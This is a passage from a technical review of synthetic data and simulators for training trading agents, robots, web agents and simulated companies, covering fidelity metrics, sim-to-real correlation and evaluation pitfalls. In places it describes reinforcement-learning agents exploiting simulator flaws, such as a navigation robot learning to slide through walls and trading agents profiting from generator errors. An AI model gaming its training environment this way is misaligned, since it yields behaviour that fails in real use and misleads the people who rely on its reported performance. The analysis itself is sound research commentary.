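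*Fiaingen* (Rožanec, Mladenić and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models trained on generated stock prices perform almost as well as models trained on real ones. These models classify price series rather than trade. In part of the comparison with other generators, the researchers kept only the generated series that most resembled the originals, which favours close copies over new scenarios.

### Scores that fit the trade

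MarathonTS suggests that a fidelity score is most useful when it measures something the task depends on. For a bond-trading agent, that might include the autocorrelation of month-end yield changes, the extra return on long bonds when the yield curve is steep, and the size of losses when yields rise quickly. A researcher can also run several simple trading rules on the real and generated series and compare their profits, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues did with one rule. Given enough data, this check would have distinguished the two markets with opposite autocorrelation.

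Some developers build trading results into the generator's training. CMS-VAE, a generator for cryptocurrency prices, includes the performance of several trading strategies in its training objective. Its developers report Sharpe ratios up to 1.4 times those obtained with competing generators. Tail-GAN similarly includes the tail risk of trading strategies in its training objective.

A generator can reproduce patterns that arose in the real data by chance. A Sharpe ratio estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 0.3, so a worthless trading rule could easily show a ratio of 0.3 in the real record. A generator trained to match that result would make the rule profitable in every synthetic decade. An agent trained on a thousand of those decades would then have overwhelming evidence for the rule, even though its original profit was luck.

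## Agents trained on synthetic markets and tested on real ones

A flawed generator usually harms a trading agent more than a forecaster. A forecaster reproduces the flaw in its predictions, but reinforcement learning favors whichever strategies earn the most reward in training, and exploiting the flaw may earn more than any strategy based on how real markets behave.

Suppose real daily returns are unpredictable but generated ones have an autocorrelation of +0.05. A forecaster trained on the generated data predicts that 5% of each day's return will carry over to the next, which raises its mean squared error on real data by only 0.25%. A trading agent trained on the same data learns to buy after every rise and sell short after every fall. With a daily volatility of 1% and trading costs of 0.02% of the value traded, it earns about 5% a year in the generated market. In the real market, its trades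 earn nothing before costs, so it loses about 5% a year.

The search adds to the problem because it favors rules whose performance the generator overstates. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 independent trading rules, none of which makes money in reality, and the generator's errors shift each rule's Sharpe ratio by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. On synthetic data, the average rule still has a ratio of about zero, but the best one has a ratio of about 0.65, and training will select it. More training on the same generator only makes that choice more certain.

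### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much a policy's value can differ between a model and reality, where value means the expected discounted sum of rewards. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a version of it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated markets give to any event in the next step, whatever the current state and action. Let R be the gap between the best and worst possible rewards in one step. Then, for any policy,

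|value in the real market − value in the generated market| ≤ εR/(1 − γ)².

The argument has two steps:

1. Using the wrong probabilities for one step changes the expected value of everything from that step onwards by at most ε times its full range, which is R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).
2. The same error can occur at every step. With discounting, the steps have a total weight of 1/(1 − γ), so the errors add up to at most εR/(1 − γ)².

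Textbook versions often have an extra factor of γ because they assume the rewards are known exactly. In trading, the reward depends on the next price, so an error in prices also causes an error in rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 10,000εR. But two values can never differ by more than R/(1 − γ), or 100R, the difference between getting the best reward at every step and getting the worst. The lemma therefore guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1%. The limit doubles for an agent that picks the best policy in the generated market, because the generated market may overstate that policy's value and understate the value of the policy that is best in the real market. The guarantee then disappears at an ε of 0.5%. To guarantee a loss below 1% of the full range, ε would have to be below 0.005%.

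No bond generator could meet this standard. If monthly yield changes are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, ε reaches 1% when the generator's average is off by 0.005 points or its volatility by about 2%. Estimates from ten years of monthly data have standard errors of 0.018 points for the average and about 6.5% for the volatility, so they are too imprecise to show whether a generator is close enough.

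A lower discount factor γ allows more generator error, since the guarantee for a single policy disappears when the error ε reaches 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the error can approach 10%, but the agent looks only about ten steps ahead.

The lemma describes the worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller. Errors can cancel out, and some have no effect on the agent's decisions. A small investor who pays no trading costs also has an easier problem, because this month's position does not restrict next month's choices. The loss from choosing the wrong position is then at most 2εR a month. For a bond whose monthly returns range from −5% to +5%, R is 10%. An ε of 1% then allows a loss of up to 0.2% a month, or 2.4% a year, which could still exceed what long bonds earn above cash.

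### An adversary inside the generator

One response to generator errors is to train the agent against the worst of them. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, published by Haochong Xia and colleagues in January 2026, does this with a GAN that generates prices from 46 US macroeconomic indicators and recent market history. Official economic figures appear with a delay, so true conditions may differ from the latest published ones. A second agent, the adversary, chooses that difference to hurt the trading agent as much as possible. If m is the adversary's change to the macroeconomic inputs and V is the trading agent's expected discounted profit, the trading agent's policy π aims for

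max over π of (min over m of V(π, m)).

The trading agent cannot observe the market conditions, m, directly. A separate network estimates a range of likely conditions from recent data, and the agent uses this estimate to decide whether to buy, sell short or stay out. Each agent trains against an average of its opponent's past policies, because two agents that keep adapting to each other's latest policy can cycle through the same policies without settling.

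Xia and colleagues first measured how closely generated data matched real data. The table gives the gap for their generator, for TimeGAN and for the closest rival, GMMN, which is trained by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy.

| Generator | Autocorrelation of returns | Autocorrelation of absolute returns | Leverage effect | Correlation between funds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TimeGAN | 0.219 | 0.132 | 0.297 | 0.367 |
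| GMMN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.222 | 0.281 |
| Macro-conditioned GAN | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 0.259 |

The new generator is the best in every column. On correlations between funds, though, it is only slightly better than GMMN, and a gap of 0.26 is still large. The autocorrelation gap of 0.039 may also matter for an agent. If it occurs at a lag of one day, a rule that follows the previous day's move could get a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 from the error alone. The comparison does not include fat tails.

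They then tested trading agents on real prices from 2021 to 2024, which had not been used to train the generator or the agents. The test covered nine exchange-traded funds, which hold commodities, currencies or stocks but not bonds. The full system had or tied for the highest Sharpe ratio on eight of the nine. Averages calculated from the published results show which parts of the system helped. The last column leaves out the fund that holds Japanese yen.

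| Version | Average Sharpe ratio, nine funds | Without the yen fund |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy and hold | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Robust agent, no generator or adversary | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Robust agent with adversary, no generator | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Robust agent with generator, random macro changes | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Robust agent with generator and adversary | 1.44 | 1.31 |

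Adding only the generator raised the Sharpe ratio on four funds, lowered it on four and left one unchanged. The average rose only because of the yen fund, where the ratio went from 0.38 to 2.43. Across the other eight funds, the average fell slightly. The yen fell so steadily in those years that staying short throughout would have given a ratio of about 1.7 before costs.

Adding the adversary to the generator produced a much more consistent gain, raising the Sharpe ratio on all nine funds by an average of 0.29. The comparison for the pound fund is doubtful, because its results without the adversary are identical to those of an unrelated baseline on all three published measures. One of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

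Realism may still matter. When the adversary changed the agent's observations directly, without a generator, the average Sharpe ratio fell. The agent became too cautious and missed profitable moves. The generator may help by turning the adversary's changes into plausible markets instead of arbitrary noise. But Xia and colleagues did not train an agent on data from TimeGAN or GMMN, so the experiment cannot show whether their generator's better fidelity scores led to better trading.

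The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. A Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5. The reported p-value of 0.002 for the adversary's gain is the lowest possible with nine funds, and it assumes the funds are independent, although three of them hold US stocks that usually rise and fall together.

### Recycling long stretches of history

*Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler source of synthetic data, and its portfolio does include bonds. The agent divides money among developed-market stocks, global government bonds and a standard mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. It trains partly on real history and partly on a circular block bootstrap, in which a block that reaches the end of the record continues from the beginning. The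 researchers first considered a Gaussian copula, which links several variables through a normal distribution, but rejected it because it misrepresents the tails.

They tried various block sizes and found that blocks of 70% to 90% of the training set worked best, which they attribute to long blocks preserving long-range dependence. Blocks that long create almost no new history, because every sequence the agent sees really happened, except around the joins. With blocks of 80%, a synthetic series consists of one stretch covering 80% of the record and part of another. On average it leaves out about 16% of the real days and repeats as many.

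The benefit therefore cannot come from new crises or regimes. More likely, the agent gains less by memorising any one episode because each series omits a different part of the past. Karzanov and colleagues similarly describe the synthetic data as a form of regularisation, which discourages overfitting.

They tested the agent on real data from three later periods and averaged the results of 20 training runs.

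| Test period | Annual return, 60/40 mix | Annual return, agent | Sharpe ratio, 60/40 mix | Sharpe ratio, agent | Largest loss from a peak, 60/40 mix | Largest loss from a peak, agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the pandemic | 5.6% | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| Pandemic | 10.5% | 12.8% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 21.6% | 26.6% |
| After the pandemic | −2.6% | −0.7% | −0.18 | −0.01 | 22.5% | 20.5% |

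The agent had a higher return than the fixed mix in all three periods. In the pandemic period it also took more risk, and its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower.

The bootstrap's contribution is harder to determine because the agent also trained with gradually rising trading costs and with a reward that compared its choice with the best allocation in hindsight. In plots of the results, the bootstrap and the rising costs worked better together than either did alone. The full version of the agent did worse than simpler versions during training but better on new data, as one would expect if it overfit less. The paper is inconsistent about how it mixed real and bootstrapped data. In the text, the agent starts on real data and then switches to bootstrapped series, but the pseudocode picks a bootstrapped series 70% of the time throughout.

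### Learning to allocate between bonds

Agents that learn to manage bonds without synthetic data provide a baseline. Gunnarsson, Mikkelsen and Oker-Blom (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bond Allocation in Global Pension Fund Portfolios*, trained an agent on real indices of US and European government bonds, corporate bonds and Treasury bills, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each day the agent chooses how much of each to hold, using economic data and the bonds' duration and convexity (the curvature in the price-yield relationship that duration ignores).

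The agent trained for 350,000 daily steps on a record that ends in 2019 and contains at most about 3,600 trading days. It therefore saw each day about 100 times on average, which is the kind of repetition synthetic data are supposed to avoid.

From January 2020 to November 2025, the better of two versions had a Sharpe ratio of 1.25, compared with 0.38 for a global index of investment-grade bonds. Its advantage almost disappeared across five successive test periods starting in 2014, when it averaged 1.23, the index 1.10 and the other version 1.09. These differences mean very little because the ratios varied between periods with a standard deviation of about 1.2. In the 2021–2023 period, when interest rates rose sharply, both versions and the index had negative ratios.

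The index is also an imperfect comparison because it excludes high-yield corporate bonds, which the agent could buy. The better version of the agent invested heavily in them from 2020 to 2022, so some of its extra return may be compensation for credit risk.

Another problem is that the test period influenced the design. Gunnarsson and colleagues write that early versions of the agent lost heavily in 2022, so they added a rule that shifts money towards shorter bonds when inflation and interest rate volatility rise. The rule is sensible, but the results for 2022 no longer show how the agent would have handled a shock its designers had not seen.

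The bond-specific inputs seem useful. Removing duration and convexity reduced one version's Sharpe ratio by 32% and the other's by 9%. A generator that produced only index returns would leave these inputs out, and an agent trained on its data would have to infer interest rate risk from past price moves.

### Prices that respond to orders

All these agents trained on price series that their orders could not change. In a real market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers. Suppose sellers offer $5 million of a bond at 100.00, another $5 million at 100.02 and $10 million at 100.05. An agent that buys $20 million pays 100.03 on average and leaves no offers at those prices. In a fixed series, it would pay 100.00 for any amount, and its purchase would not affect the next price.

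This omission teaches the agent the wrong trade size. In a fixed series, doubling the position doubles the profit. If the cost per dollar grows with the square root of the amount traded, a common approximation for stocks, the total profit from buying an amount Q is

aQ − bQ^1.5,

where a is the expected gain per dollar and b measures the price response. This profit is zero at Q = (a/b)² and highest at four ninths of that amount. For example, suppose the expected gain is 0.10% and buying 1% of a day's trading volume costs 0.05%. The profit then disappears at 4% of daily volume, and the best trade is about 1.8%. An agent trained on a fixed series has no reason to stop at either.

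Replaying the real order book solves only part of the problem. The agent's order can use up the recorded offers, but the next order in the recording comes from a trader who never saw it. Coletta, Prata and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic Market Simulations*, therefore trained a conditional GAN to stand in for all the other traders. They connected it to ABIDES, which simulates an exchange. The simulation works as follows:

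1. The GAN receives the last 50 orders, the state of the order book at each of them, and some random noise.
2. It generates one new order, with a price, a size, a direction (buy or sell) and a waiting time.
3. The exchange matches the order with existing ones and updates the book.
4. The agent under test can place its own orders at the same exchange, where they become part of the GAN's next input.

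The older approach fills the simulator with many hand-designed traders. Coletta and colleagues argue that this rarely gives realistic results because historical data do not show who placed each order or what strategy that trader used. They judged realism by stylised facts such as fat tails, volatility clustering and the link between volume and volatility. To measure the response to trading, they compared simulations with and without an agent that buys a given share of the volume. They report that their simulator did better than the hand-designed traders on both measures.

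The market's response to an agent's order is much harder to validate than the stylised facts, because nobody can rerun a real trading day without that order. Historical data can also be misleading. Buy orders often follow other buy orders because many traders have read the same good news. A GAN trained on such data may reproduce this pattern after the agent's purchase and generate more buying than the purchase itself would have caused.

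An agent can exploit this kind of error too. Suppose each order in a simulated market permanently moves the price by one cent times the square root of its size, and trades at the new price. Starting from 100.00, an agent buys nine bonds one at a time, at prices from 100.01 to 100.09, for an average of 100.05. It then sells all nine in a single order, which lowers the price by only three cents, to 100.06. The agent earns a cent per bond and can repeat this indefinitely. The generated prices might still look realistic whenever the agent is not trading.

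Reactive simulators are well suited to training market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Competitors affect how much a market maker can charge, and a fixed price series cannot represent them. Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained market makers in ABIDES, including versions that faced zero, one, five or seven competitors.

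### Bonds without an order book

ABIDES models an exchange that matches orders in a public book. Treasury futures trade in a similar way, so a comparable simulator for them seems feasible. For most corporate bonds, though, an investor typically asks a few dealers for a price, and each dealer's answer may depend on who is asking, how much they want to trade and which bonds the dealer already holds.

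A simulator of this market would have to learn how dealers set their quotes, but public records usually show only completed trades, not the quotes that investors turned down or the requests that no dealer answered. This makes trading look cheaper than it is. Suppose dealers' charges average 0.30% of the price with a standard deviation of 0.10%, and investors always ask three dealers and accept the best offer. Recorded trades would then show an average charge of about 0.22%, but an agent that could reach only one dealer would pay 0.30% on average.

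Even asking for a price can move the market, because a dealer who loses the trade still knows that somebody wants to sell and may lower the next quote. In a crisis, dealers may not quote at all. An agent that has learned to sell when spreads widen would then be unable to sell, even though a database might still list a price for the bond.

### Four standards of evidence

Researchers can test a trading agent on days chosen at random from its own history, on a later period, in live markets with pretend money (paper trading), or with real money. Each test can detect problems that the previous ones miss, but none is conclusive.

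| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random days | Memorisation of individual days | Information shared by neighbouring days, changes of regime |
| Later period | Patterns that ended with the training data | Designs adjusted after seeing the results, unrealistic trading costs |
| Paper trading | Late data, software failures, use of hindsight | The price response, trades that nobody would accept |
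| Real money | Actual costs and failed trades | Luck, because the records are short |

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, show how misleading random days can be. They asked agents built on four language models to predict which futures contracts would rise most, relative to their volatility, over the next 20 days. They used real data but hid the names and dates so that the models could not rely on what they had read about those markets. Each agent chose how to validate its predictions, and the researchers scored the agents on four later years by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

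In 26 of the 28 runs that used random days for validation, the reported correlation was more than 0.2 above the eventual one, a large error given that typical scores were about 0.1. In the 115 runs that used a later part of the training data for validation, the reported correlation was a median of 0.009 below the eventual one.

The cause is that predictions made on successive days share 19 of their 20 days of returns, so the correct answers have a correlation of about 0.95 if daily returns are independent. If an agent sets aside 20% of days at random, 96% of those days have at least one adjacent day in the training data. The model can then score well by reproducing the adjacent day's answer. Generated bond data carry the same risk when researchers cut a record into overlapping windows and divide the windows at random between training and testing.

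Testing on a later period avoids this overlap, but a single period can also mislead. Bencsik and colleagues also scored the predictions on a practice year that fell between the training data and the four later years. Among the valid runs, 96% had negative scores in the practice year, and 98% had positive scores in all four later years. The practice year was a fair test in that the agents had not trained on it, but it happened to behave unlike the years before and after. In a separate experiment with virtual money, agents could see their practice-year scores before they placed any bets, and eight of them reversed their predictions to suit that year. They lost 24 of the 25 bets they made this way, while agents lost 16 of 714 other bets.

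The experiment with virtual money also revealed practical failures that an ordinary backtest would miss. Half of the 16 agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never placed a bet. With the same instructions, models of one type scored lower in this experiment than in the offline test, perhaps because the agents had a deadline. No agent beat the platform's benchmark, but Bencsik and colleagues both run the platform and built the benchmark. Payouts depended on how accurate and original the predictions were, and there were no positions or trading costs, so the results provide little evidence about investment returns.

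Testing on prices that do not exist yet is the surest way to rule out hindsight, especially for agents whose language models were trained on text about past markets. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a platform that does this for currencies, where agents built on competing language models trade at the same time under the same conditions.

Evidence from trading with real money is rarer. In *OOM-RL* (2026), Liu and Chen describe trading Chinese shares with their own savings for 20 months, using a system that language models helped them write. A strategy that traded every day, with an annual turnover of 6,700% of the portfolio, looked highly profitable in a simulation without trading costs. In live trading, each purchase or sale cost about 0.08%. The table gives the results after costs and the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares.

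| Period | Trading days | Annualised return | CSI 300 | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July to October 2024, daily trading | 73 | 11.0% | 48.2% | 0.35 |
| October 2024 to September 2025, weekly trading | 235 | 13.6% | 19.2% | 0.91 |
| October 2025 to February 2026, weekly trading | 94 | 34.5% | 5.0% | 2.06 |
| Whole study | 402 | 18.0% | 21.2% | 0.96 |

Liu and Chen blame trading costs for the first strategy's failure, but costs can explain only part of it. At 0.08% per trade, a turnover of 6,700% costs between 5% and 11% a year, depending on whether the figure counts purchases and sales together or separately. The strategy trailed by 25 percentage points a year after allowing for the portfolio's exposure to the market. Some of the remaining shortfall may be due to bad luck over the 73 days, and some to a pattern in the old data that did not continue.

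The strong results at the end are similarly uncertain. Over 94 days, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.6, so a ratio of 2.06 is compatible with no skill. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true ratio of S from zero, at the usual 5% threshold, requires about 6.2/S² years of data, which is about six years for a ratio of 1 and 25 years for a ratio of 0.5. Liu and Chen also kept changing the system, so the 20 months are not a record of any single strategy. Over the whole period, their account gained 30.1%, while a separate passive mix of cash, a stock index fund, bonds and gold gained 39.8%.

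## Synthetic training environments for robots and software agents

Robotics researchers train and test policies in simulators because real trials are slow and expensive, but a policy often does worse on a real robot. They call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. It is easier to measure than the equivalent gap for trading agents, because researchers can run the same policy many times in a real room and in a simulated copy of that room.

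### Simulated-to-real correlation

Suppose researchers test several policies, and policy i has a success rate of sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality. The simulated-to-real correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists,

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²],

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. If it is close to 1, a developer can use the simulator to decide which policy is better. The sim-to-real gap may still be large. If every policy scores exactly 20 percentage points higher in simulation than in reality, the correlation is 1.

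The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the simulator's estimate of each policy's success rate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation is about 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, it is about 0.45, although the simulator is just as accurate. A high correlation across good and bad policies therefore doesn't show that the simulator can distinguish between two good ones.

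*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports a similar effect for single trials. The correlation between matched simulated and real trials was 0.70 for a policy with an average real score of 0.25. It was −0.05 for another policy in a setting where its average real score was 0.98, because there were almost no failures to predict.

### Robots that slid along walls

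In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed judging simulators mainly by how well agents' performance in simulation correlates with their performance in reality, instead of by how realistic the simulators look. They trained nine navigation agents in the Habitat simulator, then scanned a real room and imported the scan into the simulator. Each agent made 45 trips in the real room and 45 in the copy. The real trips took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

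They first used settings close to those of a 2019 competition held entirely in simulation. All but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short routes. This score is zero for a failed trip and otherwise equals the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled.

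Part of the problem was how the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something. The simulator then measured the move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. The simulated robot learned to exploit this shortcut through reinforcement learning, much as a trading agent learns to exploit errors in generated prices.

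Kadian and colleagues then tested the same agents under 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score. It also reduced the number of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order from 9 to 5 out of 36.

These figures probably make the tuned simulator look better than it is, because the researchers chose its settings using the same nine agents. Even without that tuning, a correlation of 0.84 from only nine agents would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97.

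It is less clear that the flaw damaged the training. Kadian and colleagues say that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world. But in their results, the three agents trained with sliding had an average real route score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The six also trained with random movement errors, so the difference may not be due to sliding alone. The evidence is stronger that the flaw made the simulator a poor predictor of agents' real performance, which matters to anyone who uses a generated market for backtests.

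### Robot evaluations since 2025

Recent work mostly concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn from demonstrations on real robots, and the simulator is a cheaper way to test them. A high correlation between simulated and real performance is therefore evidence that simulation can replace some real testing, but it provides little evidence about whether simulation can replace real training.

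In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a simulated scene from a two-to-five-minute video scan. Software reconstructs the scene both as thousands of small coloured discs, which make it look realistic, and as a solid surface for a physics engine. They also fine-tune each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations so that it adapts to the simulator's images. These demonstrations don't have to come from the test scene or task.

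*MolmoSpaces* (2026) and *WorldComposer* (2026) also report strong correlations for simulated scenes. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a neural network predicts the next camera image from the current image and the robot's action. Jain and colleagues found in 2025 that openly available models of this kind could not simulate physical contact reliably, so *RoboWorld*'s result suggests quick progress. RoboArena, listed in the table, is a large benchmark of policies on real robots.

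| Simulator | Comparison with real robots | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| PolaRiS | Several real scenes, average | 0.90 |
| PolaRiS | RoboArena scores | 0.98 |
| MolmoSpaces | RoboArena, picking up objects | 0.96 |
| WorldComposer | Four policies, three tasks | 0.91 |
| RoboWorld | RoboArena, eight policies | 0.99 |

MolmoSpaces also had positive correlations for opening and closing things, but with wider error bars because there were fewer real trials.

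Some published correlations between simulated and real results don't show whether a simulator can pick the better of two policies. *X2Real* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 for all tasks, but apparently by comparing one policy's scores on different tasks, which shows only that tasks that are hard in reality tend to be hard in the simulator. When the task was putting a spoon into a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the way it succeeded differed between simulation and reality.

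All these figures come from the simulators' developers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing simulators, using the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks, and finds weaker results. The average correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. With only five policies, any single correlation is very uncertain. A value of 0.79 would have a 95% range from about −0.3 to 0.99.

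The same experiment tested how policies fail when researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of the scene, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on average, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance much more than unfamiliar objects did, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

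REALM became a better test after the policies were fine-tuned a little in it. With ten simulated demonstrations per task, the average correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and the pattern of failures came closer to reality. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator.

A simulator can also help a developer decide when to stop training. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) follows policies as they learn to pack toys and route ropes. One toy-packing policy did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. Absolute scores were less reliable. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator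 than on the real robot.

### Domain randomisation

Instead of making one simulator as exact as possible, a developer can train the policy in many different versions of it. This is domain randomisation. At the start of each training run, the simulator draws new values for things like friction, weight, lighting and the delay between a command and a movement. If m is one set of values and V(π, m) is the expected reward of policy π in that version, training aims for

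max over π of (average over m of V(π, m)).

The adversarial method in the previous section uses the worst m instead of the average. In both cases, the policy cannot depend on a detail that changes from one version to the next. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.9 in training, a robot that works only at 0.6 will earn little reward. The real friction then only needs to lie within or close to that range, so nobody has to measure it exactly, but the policy may be more cautious than one designed for the true value.

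In the best-known early demonstration, in 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated images with deliberately unrealistic, random textures. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Kadian and colleagues mention another success, in which Tan and colleagues used domain randomisation to train a four-legged robot to walk in simulation, and it also walked robustly in reality.

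The results of Kadian and colleagues include a small experiment of the same kind. Six of their agents trained without sliding but with random errors in the robot's movements, at either half or full strength. The table gives route scores in the real room, and its last column is for agents trained with sliding and no movement errors.

| What the agent sees | Half-strength errors | Full-strength errors | No errors, sliding allowed |
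|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measured distances | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Distances estimated from colour images | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Colour images | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Agents trained with stronger simulated movement errors navigated better in the real world with all three kinds of input. Yet the simulator had predicted real performance best with no movement errors, and Kadian and colleagues suspect that the simulated errors did not resemble the real robot's. If so, the errors were useful in training without being realistic. Fidelity and utility can therefore also differ when a less accurate simulator produces a better agent.

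The evidence is limited because there was apparently only one training run per setting and 45 real trips per agent. The agent that used colour images also did best with no errors, although the change in sliding may have affected this.

The nearest equivalent in trading is the version of the previous section's macro-conditioned system that randomly changed its economic inputs. Its results were mixed. A robot designer knows roughly how much friction can vary, but nobody has a similar range for how inflation might affect bond yields in a regime that has not occurred yet.

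### Web agents trained on copies of websites

Language-model agents that use websites provide some of the clearest evidence that synthetic training can transfer. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained models to operate a web browser from screenshots. Real sites are awkward for training because many tasks require a login or have consequences, such as sending an email or paying for a flight. They therefore built working copies:

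1. People use the real site, and the researchers record what they do.
2. A coding agent writes a copy with its own pages and database, and fills it with invented but consistent data.
3. People review the copy and the agent corrects it, usually three to five times.
4. A language model with access to the copy proposes tasks, and a stronger agent built on GPT-5.4 attempts them.
5. Automated checks discard failed and inefficient attempts, and the smaller model learns to imitate the rest.

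To test transfer, Awadallah and colleagues copied four real websites, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the copies, and tested it on the live sites. They trained the control model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. The last column gives results for the full Fara1.5 model of the same size, which also learned from many live websites.

| Live website | Control | With copies | Full model |
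|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The model improved on all four sites despite differences in layout, advertising and loading times. This is a good TSTR result for the additional data, since in the experiment the model trained only on copies of these sites and was tested on the live ones. Some of the gain may come from more practice at using a browser, because the control model had less training data. Training another model on the same amount of data from copies of unrelated sites would separate the two effects.

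The training method may also have helped. The model imitated another agent's successful attempts instead of searching for rewards itself, so it had less opportunity to find and exploit flaws in the copies.

The transfer test used public websites. Awadallah and colleagues also built six environments for activities such as email, calendars and bookings, and the nine-billion-parameter model completed 72% of new tasks in them. They did not report the same test on real email accounts or bookings, where a synthetic environment is most useful.

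*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) trains a small agent in synthetic environments whose tasks and outcomes the researchers had verified, then tests it on three independently built web benchmarks. Performance improved on all three, with the largest gains on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which were more similar to the training tasks. Those benchmarks are also artificial websites, so they test transfer to another group's simulation. This is easier to arrange than a live test but provides weaker evidence about real use.

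### Generated companies

Companies rarely release their internal records, so researchers have begun to generate entire synthetic businesses, with customers, emails and databases. Here too, fidelity is easier to score than utility. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) tested three generators of linked data tables on two datasets. Scores for how well individual columns matched the real data ranged from 64% to 74%, while scores for usefulness in machine learning ranged from 27% to 80%. Judged on the fidelity scores alone, the generators would have seemed about equally good.

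Some developers have no real data to compare their synthetic data with. The system in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) invents companies with no real counterpart, so its developers look for signs of artificial generation, such as timestamps that advance in identical steps. They also train a classifier to distinguish the data from a shuffled copy. If the classifier fails, the columns are unrelated to one another, which would be unrealistic. Data that pass these checks are coherent, but the invented company may still behave unlike any real one.

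*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies a more demanding standard by checking how the market responds to decisions in a simulated online shop with customers, suppliers and competitors. This is closer to what an agent needs than a realistic snapshot, for the same reason that a trading simulator must respond realistically to orders.

In one test, a four-week price cut of 20% raised sales by 71%. Sales stayed 31% higher for the next four weeks because recent sales improved the products' position in search results. In another test, products that ran out of stock for two weeks were still selling 36% less than normal in week 26. Extra advertising raised sales, but 84% of the additional units were sales taken from competitors.

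Zeng and colleagues compare these responses with published research and with Amazon's description of its search rankings. The agreement is partly built in, since they programmed the simulator to rank products with more recent sales higher. The size and duration of the effects are more informative because the researchers did not set them directly. They acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether the results hold in other versions of the simulated market.

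The study warns that agents may learn patterns that exist only in the simulator, which it calls simulator overfitting. It presents its fidelity tests as a way to reduce this risk, but it did not check whether they do. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that followed written instructions. They were not trained in the simulator, and none ran a real business. The study therefore provides direct evidence of the simulator's fidelity but no direct evidence that skills learned in it transfer to real businesses.

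*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) likewise generates company databases and documents to test agents rather than train them. The data passed nearly all the consistency checks, and the tasks could distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. That is useful for a benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the agents would rank in the same order on a real company's data.

### Simulated people and investors

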